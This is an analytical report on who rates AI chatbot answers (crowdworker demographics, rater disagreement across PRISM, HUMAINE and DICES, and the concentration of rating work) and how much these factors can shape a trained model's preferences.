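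This comparison shows that tuning changed the vocabulary, but it can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned version had gone through both. Juzek and Ward reply that supervised fine-tuning isn't known to cause overuse of words. This is weak reassurance, because supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments on political stances. Testing a copy of the model saved between the two stages would help separate their effects.

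To find out whether people like the overused words, the researchers had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions that were too long or too short and any that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier study, which kept "delve" out of the test. They scored the remaining 8,710 by how heavily each used words from the new list, giving more weight to the words that had increased most. They then selected 30 pairs of similar length with very different scores.

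Juzek and Ward recruited the 400 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They wanted a group resembling the raters AI companies hire, so they chose people from lower-income countries where English is official or widely used. Ninety percent were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each participant judged 20 of the pairs. They chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time and the other version 47.6%.

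That result excludes nearly half the participants (46.8%). The researchers dropped 158 people for failing attention checks hidden in the text, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. They note that such losses are common in online studies, and dropping people who weren't reading is sensible. But one of their explanations for overused words is that hurried raters skim and treat certain words as signs of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed some of the people most likely to show the effect.

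The evidence for this preference is also weaker than the main test suggests. That test gives a probability below 1% that a result this lopsided would arise by chance, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each remaining person supplied about 19 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4%. Its z-score of 33.2 measures the distance from zero instead of from an even split. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above 50%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

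Even if real, a preference of this size probably wouldn't explain Llama's vocabulary by itself. In the reward formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. Even if training magnified that gap tenfold, the odds of the preferred version would rise only 2.6 times, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Participants also didn't seem to like "nuanced". When the high-scoring version in a pair contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out as typical of AI.

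The experiment also can't show that location matters, because nobody from a richer country took part, and Americans might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. Almost all the words that chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so young raters anywhere might favor them. The obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with British and American participants, but that would need more people. If those participants had no preference, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require at least 6,800 usable ratings from each group, or about 670 recruits per group at the same exclusion rate.

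## How do workers on crowdsourcing platforms differ from the public?

Some people who rate AI answers find the work on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where members choose short paid tasks to do. Two of these platforms, MTurk and Prolific, also supply participants for academic surveys, so social scientists have compared the platforms' workers with the public. These comparisons are far more detailed than AI developers' descriptions of their own raters, but most cover only Americans.

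The MTurk figures are now historical, but they describe the workforce that Anthropic drew on for its 2022 datasets. More than 500,000 workers once used the platform, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, and in August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close MTurk on September 30.

### MTurk and Prolific workers beside the public

*Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) compared 446 American MTurk workers with respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), which survey a random sample of the population.

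| Share of each group | MTurk workers | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 34% |
| 60 or older | 4% | 33% |
| College degree | 65% | 27% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 11% | 13% |
| Democrat | 44% | 33% |
| Republican | 20% | 29% |
| Liberal (slightly to extremely) | 56% | 36% |
| Conservative (slightly to extremely) | 22% | 36% |
| Christian | 46% | 59% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 39% | 13% |

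MTurk workers were more than twice as likely as the public to have a degree but no more likely to live in a high-income household, perhaps because so many of them were young.

The newest detailed figures for Prolific come from Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They surveyed 1,510 Americans in late 2024 and paid for the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which uses quotas to match the US population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation. The sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but 51% of its members had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 32% in the census figures (rescaled because the published census column adds up to only 78%). Fewer than 1% hadn't finished high school, compared with about 11% of the public.

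Only 6% of the Prolific sample reported an income of $100,000 or more, against 39% in the census. A gap that wide may mean some people gave their own income instead of their household's.

The census doesn't ask about politics or religion, so the researchers compared those using a second sample of 1,099 people. The polling company Ipsos and other firms had recruited them to match the census on six traits, including education and income. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the Ipsos sample 3.14. Pauketat and colleagues count 36% of the Prolific sample as non-religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. The Ipsos figure seems to leave out atheists, because the table lists only the more common answers. The true gap could therefore be as small as nine points. In the Prolific sample, 64% had held a conversation with an AI or robot,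 compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

There are few comparable figures for Upwork, probably because researchers rarely recruit survey participants from a freelance marketplace. OpenAI and Anthropic hand-picked their few dozen Upwork raters, so they aren't good evidence of what Upwork's members are like in general.

### Anthropic's red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 American workers who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on MTurk and 17 on Upwork. After each message, the worker saw two replies from the model and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used many of these choices to train a reward model.

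The paper reports that 66% of the workers had a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census, and that 79% were White, compared with 75.8%. These comparisons need care because only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey, and the published figures also seem to include Anthropic's 28 select workers. Without them, 64% had a degree and 82% were White.

The comparison by race also makes the pool look closer to the public than it was. The census figure of 75.8% for White people includes Hispanic people who identify as White, whereas Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic" as a separate answer. In the census figures that Pauketat and colleagues use, White people who aren't Hispanic make up 58% of the population. White workers were therefore probably overrepresented on the red team by closer to 20 percentage points than three, unless several Hispanic workers answered "White".

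None of the respondents was under 25, and only two were 65 or older. A quarter were under 35, whereas 31% of Chandler and colleagues' MTurk workers were under 30. So a platform's average is a rough guide to the people who do any particular job on it. Anthropic didn't ask about politics, but if the red team resembled Chandler and colleagues' sample in that respect, liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one.

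The work was also unevenly shared, with about 50 workers carrying out 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for some group that started with a given letter.

Whether an attack succeeded was also partly a matter of opinion. Three Upwork reviewers each judged a sample of 1,000 conversations. On a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 (1 is perfect). It rose to 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the ratings to yes or no.

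### How platforms filter people

Crowdworkers differ from the public first in who joins. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls turning to MTurk in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home. The work also attracted single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities. Membership can also change quickly. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a blogger skewed Prolific's membership in July 2021 by recommending it to an audience of mostly young women. By contrast, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite research finding that an influx to MTurk in March 2020 made samples less attentive but more like the US population.

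Customers then commonly require a 95% approval rating and a minimum number of completed tasks, which favors experienced workers. MTurk also gave some workers "Masters" status for accurate work, but this filter may not change demographics much. Walters, Christakis and Wright (2018), in *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, compared 393 Masters with 591 ordinary workers and found only one significant difference, in the share of women (48% against 41%). Their survey was short and easy, though, and harder work might have shown more differences between the groups.

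Qualified workers still choose their own tasks. Cohen and colleagues explain that crowdsourcing platforms list each study with its content, length and pay, whereas a survey panel invites people who have already signed up. Someone who distrusts chatbots can skip a chatbot task. The time of posting also affects who takes part. Walters and colleagues posted their survey at 2 p.m. Eastern time each day, when many people with office jobs would have been busy.

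Researchers discard people who fail attention checks. In the Prolific experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), these checks removed 1,181 of 5,077 participants, or 23%. The researchers had balanced recruitment by gender and ideology, but the remaining sample was more educated than the public.

Careless answers are more common among younger and less educated people, although Raynes (2026), in slides for the polling company Gallup, found them in every group. Chandler and colleagues gave a short test of attention and basic English to participants on Prime Panels, a service that combines several survey panels. The 32% who failed could still finish the survey, so their answers could be compared with those of people who passed. Those who failed were more often Black (14% against 7%), less often college graduates (43% against 52%) and more likely to say they believed in God (88% against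 80%). Some of these differences may not be real, because people who click at random also give false answers about themselves. Random clicking would pull the results of a yes-or-no question toward 50%, so it can't explain the higher figure for belief in God, but a habit of answering "yes" could.

*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a study of 13,053 people, found that two checks early in a survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative. It also found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the public more closely, even in attitudes, but their answers were often less valid. Cohen and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people on Prolific gave good answers but were less representative, while those on MTurk did badly on both.

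Demographic quotas can correct imbalances in who joins, qualifies and volunteers, but only on the traits they cover. They can also make up for failed attention checks if the researcher keeps recruiting until enough people in each group have passed. They can't bring in people who never join a platform, or make the 60-year-olds who do join typical of their age. Quotas can also hide an imbalance within a trait they cover. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) used Prolific's quotas for age, gender and party and got 31% Democrats, 26% Republicans and 43% independents. The Democratic share rose when it included independents who said they leaned Democratic.

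### Differences that remain after weighting

Researchers can also reweight a sample after collecting it. In Chandler and colleagues' MTurk sample, about 19 people were 60 or older. To match the ANES, each of them would have to be counted between seven and eight times, and together they would represent a third of the country. The result is accurate only if older people on MTurk think like older people elsewhere.

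Workers on crowdsourcing platforms differ politically from the public, and age and education probably don't fully explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues used data from 2021 to compare people of the same age and education. Workers on Prolific, on MTurk and on a filtered version of MTurk were all more liberal than the American National Election Studies (ANES) sample and more likely to be Democrats. Walters and colleagues found differences in health after adjusting for sex, race, education, income and employment. MTurk workers were more than twice as likely as the public to screen positive for depression, and about half as likely to have had a flu shot.

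Pauketat and colleagues compared attitudes toward AI in samples from Prolific and Ipsos. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. With more than 1,000 people in each sample, even small differences can be statistically significant, but some were sizable. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample also saw less risk in AI.

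The researchers had weighted the Prolific sample only by age, sex and ethnicity, so education or politics might have explained the remaining differences. To check, they used a statistical method that estimates how much of a gap measured traits can account for. Traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. For four of the six attitudes they tested, accounting for these traits widened the gap. The Ipsos sample also consisted of volunteers from online panels, so the study shows that the two sources disagree but doesn't prove that Ipsos was closer to the public's actual views.

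Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) provides firmer evidence, though it covers survey panels instead of crowdsourcing platforms. Samples of volunteers were about half as accurate as samples from panels that recruit at random, even after Pew corrected for demographic differences by weighting each sample on 12 variables, including religion and voter registration. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling volunteer panels representative (quoted in Langer, 2026).

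### Why experiments can work on an unusual sample

Many experiments nevertheless give much the same result on these platforms as elsewhere. Chandler and colleagues repeated several well-known ones, including one in which participants imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five people. On MTurk, 78% of participants would turn it onto a track where it would kill one person instead, but only 31% would push a bystander in front of it. Among the Prime Panels participants who passed the screening test, the figures were 89% and 31%. Familiarity may explain part of the 11-point difference on turning the trolley, since 61% of the MTurk workers said they had seen the problem before.

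An experiment can succeed on an unrepresentative sample because it measures the difference between two randomly chosen halves of that sample. Suppose average support for a policy is m among the public and m + b among the platform's workers, and reading a certain argument raises it by t in either group. The difference between workers who read the argument and workers who didn't is (m + b + t) − (m + b) = t, so the bias b cancels. A survey of the workers would give m + b, which includes the bias.

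The differences don't cancel out when an argument affects platform workers differently from the public. Earlier research had found that Americans become more opposed to abortion after considering God's view of it. Chandler and colleagues found a shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale among Prime Panels participants who passed the screening test, but almost none (0.06) on MTurk, where 45% of workers said they weren't religious. Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, warn that success with one experiment doesn't guarantee success with the next.

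Training on preferences, like a survey, depends on average opinion. A pool of raters with three times the public's share of atheists and agnostics may choose a secular reply to a grieving user more often than the public would. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove this kind of bias, though it does cancel out a rater's general harshness, which applies to both answers.

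## How much do raters' backgrounds change the ratings they give?

Groups of raters judge chatbot conversations differently on average, but people within a group usually differ from each other much more than the groups do. Some studies compare groups' average ratings, while others test how well a person's background predicts their ratings. A difference between group averages can matter and still be nearly useless for predicting an individual's ratings, so the two kinds of study can seem to conflict when they don't.

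### What changed with the sample in PRISM

The most detailed public data on preferences come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers on Prolific, born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They matched the American and British samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, although some imbalance remained. For the rest of the world, they recruited separately in 33 countries and set quotas so that Europe wouldn't dominate. The full sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

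Participants first filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less on whether a chatbot should reflect their values (the average was 54, and scores varied widely).

Each participant then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good, so participants'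 backgrounds could easily affect their ratings.

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies, the first on the topics people raised. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than participants from any other region. The researchers tested many links between background and topic, and 11% passed a threshold that only 1% would pass by chance, so most of those links are probably real, though about one in eleven may not be. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. For example, one cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People differed in which replies they preferred even when the questions were the same.

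The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one's replies outscored the others'. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of these differences are probably noise, because results varied so much between random samples of 100 participants that the top ten models were nearly tied. The American and British samples were allotted at least 300 participants each, which left at most 900 for all other regions combined.

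Rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Participants tended to give lower scores to refusals and higher scores to longer replies, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the census-matched samples, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample rated poorly. In the United States, all-male panels also made worse choices for the public than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but they left non-White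 people worse off.

No panel of raters could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, American participants rated it highest at most 45% of the time. This was well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

### Age and model rankings

A much larger comparison, HUMAINE, found bigger differences by age than by ethnicity or politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two unnamed models at once, and then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. The researchers weighted the overall results to match the census. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing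 that careful sampling matters.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people in both countries. These age differences are less likely to be due to chance because they went in the same direction in both countries.

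Ranks can exaggerate differences in taste, though. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age gap may partly reflect what older people ask about. Age was the largest of the three factors Petrova and colleagues examined, but they didn't compare people by gender or education.

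Rankings can also change with the language users write in. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, into four groups by the language of the user's message. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did noticeably worse in some languages. Voters in those languages may want the same things as everyone else but get worse answers from Gemini.

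HUMAINE provides little evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when they compared models on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Most of the conversations were requests for information, which seldom create an opportunity for a dangerous response.

### Safety ratings in DICES

Google researchers and academic colleagues built the DICES dataset to study disagreement about safety (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). It uses conversations in which people tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe replies. One part contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans, so differences between groups of raters in this part can't arise from one group seeing worse material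 than another.

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe", and about a third of all ratings were "unsafe".

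Google's safety experts disagreed with most raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% of all the conversations unsafe when most raters didn't, and the reverse happened in 4%. Among ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, but White raters did by two others.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combines both parts of DICES, for a total of 252 raters and about 100,000 ratings. It opens with a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters (36%). If the groups didn't differ, a gap at least this wide would still arise about one time in 40, and the researchers had 350 conversations to choose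 from. The history of lynching makes chance an unlikely explanation here, but a list of the widest gaps in DICES would probably include some that arose by chance.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by ethnicity alone or gender alone after accounting for other traits. When they considered the two together, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. These estimates depend on few people, since the pool had 46 South Asian and 24 other Asian raters, counting both sexes.

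The findings on this group are weaker still, because the study had only ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the plausible values run from 0.8 to 15.7, so there may be no difference. They also tested ethnicity in combination with age, education, how harmful the conversation was and when the data were collected. With that many combinations and so few people, some striking results are likely to be due to chance.

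Age strongly affected ratings in the paper's analysis, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. In one passage, each generation gives about 35% fewer "safe" ratings than the next younger one. Elsewhere, the researchers conclude that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first round of data collection to 11% in the third, a far larger change than among White raters. The third round included more harmful conversations, and the researchers suggest that raters of color may be more sensitive to harm. But the first round recruited people in both India and the United States, while the third recruited only Americans, so some of the apparent sensitivity could be a difference between South Asians in the two countries.

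D3CODE, another dataset, is meant for studying disagreement across cultures, though it covers online comments instead of chatbot conversations. According to *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), it contains 4,554 comments, each rated for offensiveness by about 32 people. The raters were unanimous on only 0.5% of the comments. Unanimity is rare among 32 people using a five-point scale, so this figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement was cultural.

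### Predicting one person's ratings

Knowing someone's background usually doesn't help much in predicting how they will rate a particular text. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten sets of ratings, mostly of social media posts, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The raters' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance (a measure of spread) in each set of ratings. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded people's attitudes and habits as well as their demographics. By comparison, traits like these explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

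The texts explained up to about 70% of the variance in ratings, because some posts are plainly more toxic than others. Much of the remaining variance came from neither the texts nor the raters' recorded traits. Hu and Collier used a simple model that ignores combinations of traits, so they may have underestimated the effect of background. None of their ten datasets consisted of chatbot conversations.

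The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing raters' demographic groups helps to predict their individual ratings. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 American raters would label online comments for toxicity, then added a component for each demographic group. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 both with and without the gender component, and 62.4 when the researchers shuffled people into groups at random. However, the model had already learned from each person's other ratings, which left little for demographics to add.

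In a later experiment, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) trained Llama 3 to predict ratings in five datasets, including the American part of DICES. They tested it both on raters it had seen in training and on new ones. For raters it had seen, adding their age, gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions, but adding an ID number helped much more. The gains from demographics came mainly for raters with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the traits to identify individuals. For new raters, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone. A small group difference would be hard to learn from the 104 raters in the DICES data, though, so that result doesn't rule one out. All the raters were in the United States, so the experiment couldn't measure differences between countries.

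Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They built a model with specialized parts that can handle different demographic groups. For every group they examined, it predicted individual toxicity ratings better than the models they compared it with. That advantage disappeared on the DICES dataset, where they describe the demographic signal as weak. The model was also given each rater's identity, and on most of the datasets nearly all the test raters had appeared in training, so the results don't show that demographics can predict new raters' ratings.

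Developers who try to include more groups in AI feedback by telling a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman could end up misrepresenting those groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this approach with 23 open models on tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails. Without a profile, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding profiles moved the predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

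### Why a weak predictor can still matter

Suppose two groups choose between answers X and Y. Group A picks X 55% of the time and group B picks it 45% of the time. If you guess X for everyone in group A and Y for everyone in group B, you'll be right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

The share of variance explained is just as unimpressive. Across both groups, people choose X half the time, so the variance of a single choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, which contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025 / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance. Larger gaps give these results:

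| Group A picks X | Group B picks X | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses without knowing the group | Correct guesses knowing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1% | 50% | 55% |
| 65% | 35% | 9% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 55% | 75% |

But if 1,001 people from group A vote on the two answers, X wins 99.9% of the time, and if the voters come from group B, Y wins just as often. Individual votes are still hard to predict, but personal differences largely cancel out in the total, while the difference between groups remains.

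Training that optimizes strongly for reward (β = 10) can magnify a small shift in the rater pool's preferences. Under the idealized formula, cutting group A from 60% to 40% of the pool would lower the pool's preference for X from 51% to 49%, but it would lower the assistant's use of X from about 60% to about 40%.

If two equal-sized groups choose X half the time overall, the gap between their rates of choosing X is the square root of the share of variance that group membership explains. The 0.5% to 10.6% that Hu and Collier found would then correspond to gaps of 7 to 33 percentage points. This conversion is rough, because they combined several traits and most of their datasets used rating scales. Still, it suggests that demographics can explain under a tenth of the variance while groups differ enough to change which answer wins. In the lynching conversation, Black and White raters were 34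 points apart, but race explains only about 11% of the variance in their ratings.

A small pool of raters won't reliably reveal a small difference. If three raters from group A judge each pair of answers, the majority chooses X only 57% of the time. A developer would need many raters per pair, or many similar pairs, to distinguish the group's preference from individual disagreement.

### Which differences turn up repeatedly

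Most consistently, people react more strongly to material about their own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which LGBTQ raters found homophobic content more toxic than other people did. Homan and colleagues describe a study that found clearer links between demographics and ratings for anti-Black posts than for merely vulgar ones. The lynching conversation fits this pattern, and so does the gap between men and women that Ali and colleagues found, because their prompts were related to gender. However, most of the supporting studies used social media posts, so there is less evidence from chatbot conversations.

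Gender seems to matter much less when the material isn't about a particular group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study that found no significant differences between men and women on four labeling tasks, and Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of gender on its own in the DICES dataset.

There is better evidence for age as a general influence. It had the largest effect on rankings in HUMAINE, and Xu and colleagues found that an age category was the strongest demographic predictor in three of their five datasets. Ethnicity was strongest in the other two, including DICES. These results don't show whether older raters are stricter or more lenient overall, and the direction may depend on the task.

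Results for combinations of two or more traits are the least reliable. Dividing the 104 raters in the American part of DICES by five ethnic groups, three age groups and two sexes leaves an average of between three and four people in each combination.

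## How much can a few raters sway a model?

In the American part of DICES, every rater judged the same 350 conversations, so each person counted equally. Companies that have published figures on their own preference data divided the work less evenly. When a few people do most of the rating, the dataset depends heavily on their habits, whatever group they belong to.

### How unevenly raters share the work

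Half of Anthropic's roughly 30 select workers came from MTurk, and they usually supplied 80 to 85% of the weekly comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers tended to take on more tasks than those from Upwork and had an incentive to finish them quickly.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. The paper reports that 56 contractors wrote example answers and compared the model's answers, and that the top five provided around half the data.

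Volunteers also divide the work unevenly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with 461,292 quality ratings from a project that attracted more than 13,500 volunteers. A small number of "power users" contributed a significant share, and the researchers warn that the dataset probably overrepresents these users' values. The project's website encouraged heavy use by awarding points and ranking contributors on leaderboards. On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, about 20% of contributors supply about 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

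Some newer datasets divide the work more evenly among raters. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people for their Community Alignment dataset, with an average of 65 per person and a median of 67. If a few people had done most of the work, the average would be far above the median. The figures for PRISM are also close, with an average of 18 and a median of 19.

### The effective number of raters

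A single figure can summarize how concentrated a dataset is. Take each rater's share of the data, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

N_eff = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The result is the effective number of raters. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents on a social network, applies the same formula to authors and interprets the result as the number of equal contributors that would produce the same concentration.

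If 30 raters each supply the same amount of data, the formula gives 30. Suppose instead that five of them supply 12% each and the other 25 supply 1.6% each. The squares of these shares add up to 5 × 0.12² + 25 × 0.016² = 0.0784, so the formula gives 1 / 0.0784, or about 13.

The formula uses squares because it measures how much a pool's overall preference depends on who happened to join. Suppose individual raters differ in how often they choose answer X over answer Y, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percentage points. For pools recruited at random, the standard deviation of the overall preference is 20 divided by the square root of the effective number of raters. This is 3.7 points for 30 raters who contribute equally and 5.6 points for the unequal pool. Collecting more comparisons from the same people in the same proportions doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

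The published figures are detailed enough to calculate an upper limit for three pools:

| Pool | People | Concentration | Effective raters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 56 | 5 people supplied about 50% | 18 |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | about 30 | about 15 people supplied 80–85% | 20–22 |
| Anthropic, red team (2022) | 324 | about 50 people supplied 80% | 77 |

These limits assume that the work was split evenly within the busier group and within the rest. The true numbers are probably lower.

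When a few raters supply much of the data, the dataset also depends more on who they are. Suppose the unequal pool prefers X 52% of the time, and a new rater who chooses X 50 percentage points less often replaces one who supplies 12% of the data. The pool's preference for X would fall by six points, to 46%. In the idealized formula with strong optimization (β = 10), X's share of the assistant's answers would drop from 69% to 17%. Replacing one of the 25 less active raters in the same way would lower it only to 62%.

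When two models are nearly tied, a couple of votes can change which one ranks higher. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena. In both votes, a much weaker model had beaten a version of GPT-4. This result is about ranking finished models, so it doesn't show that two votes could noticeably change a model in training.

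The effective number of raters doesn't measure how varied their views are. Thirteen people from one vendor may think alike. Ratings can also be more concentrated on some topics than in the dataset as a whole. For example, someone who supplied 1.6% of all comparisons could have made most of the ones about religion.

### Do models learn the rater or the task?

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models pick up the habits of the people who write their training data. They used three datasets written by crowdworkers. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the workers wrote multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, they wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

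The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to recognize the five most productive writers in each dataset from their text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for those in MNLI.

They then trained models to do the tasks themselves and tested them on examples written by people who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five sets of new writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on randomly chosen questions. The largest drop comes from a test on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

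To check whether new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out all of one productive writer's examples, then moved 10 to 30% of them into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the models had previously done worse because they hadn't learned the writer's habits. Accuracy barely changed for MNLI, perhaps because it had far more examples, divided more evenly among 380 writers.

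These findings apply most directly to supervised fine-tuning, where models imitate answers that people have written. Raters who only compare answers contribute no wording, so a model has less to recognize them by. But comparisons and ratings can still reveal personal habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model each rater's ID number improved its predictions of their ratings much more than giving it their demographic traits.

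Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's answers appealed only to the contractors who trained it. They hired other raters from the same vendors, didn't give them the screening test, and used none of their judgments for training. These new raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did.

This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT's advantage came from the particular tastes of about 40 people, or from hiring people who agreed with the researchers. The test is much weaker evidence about questions people disagree on, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with very different values could all prefer InstructGPT.

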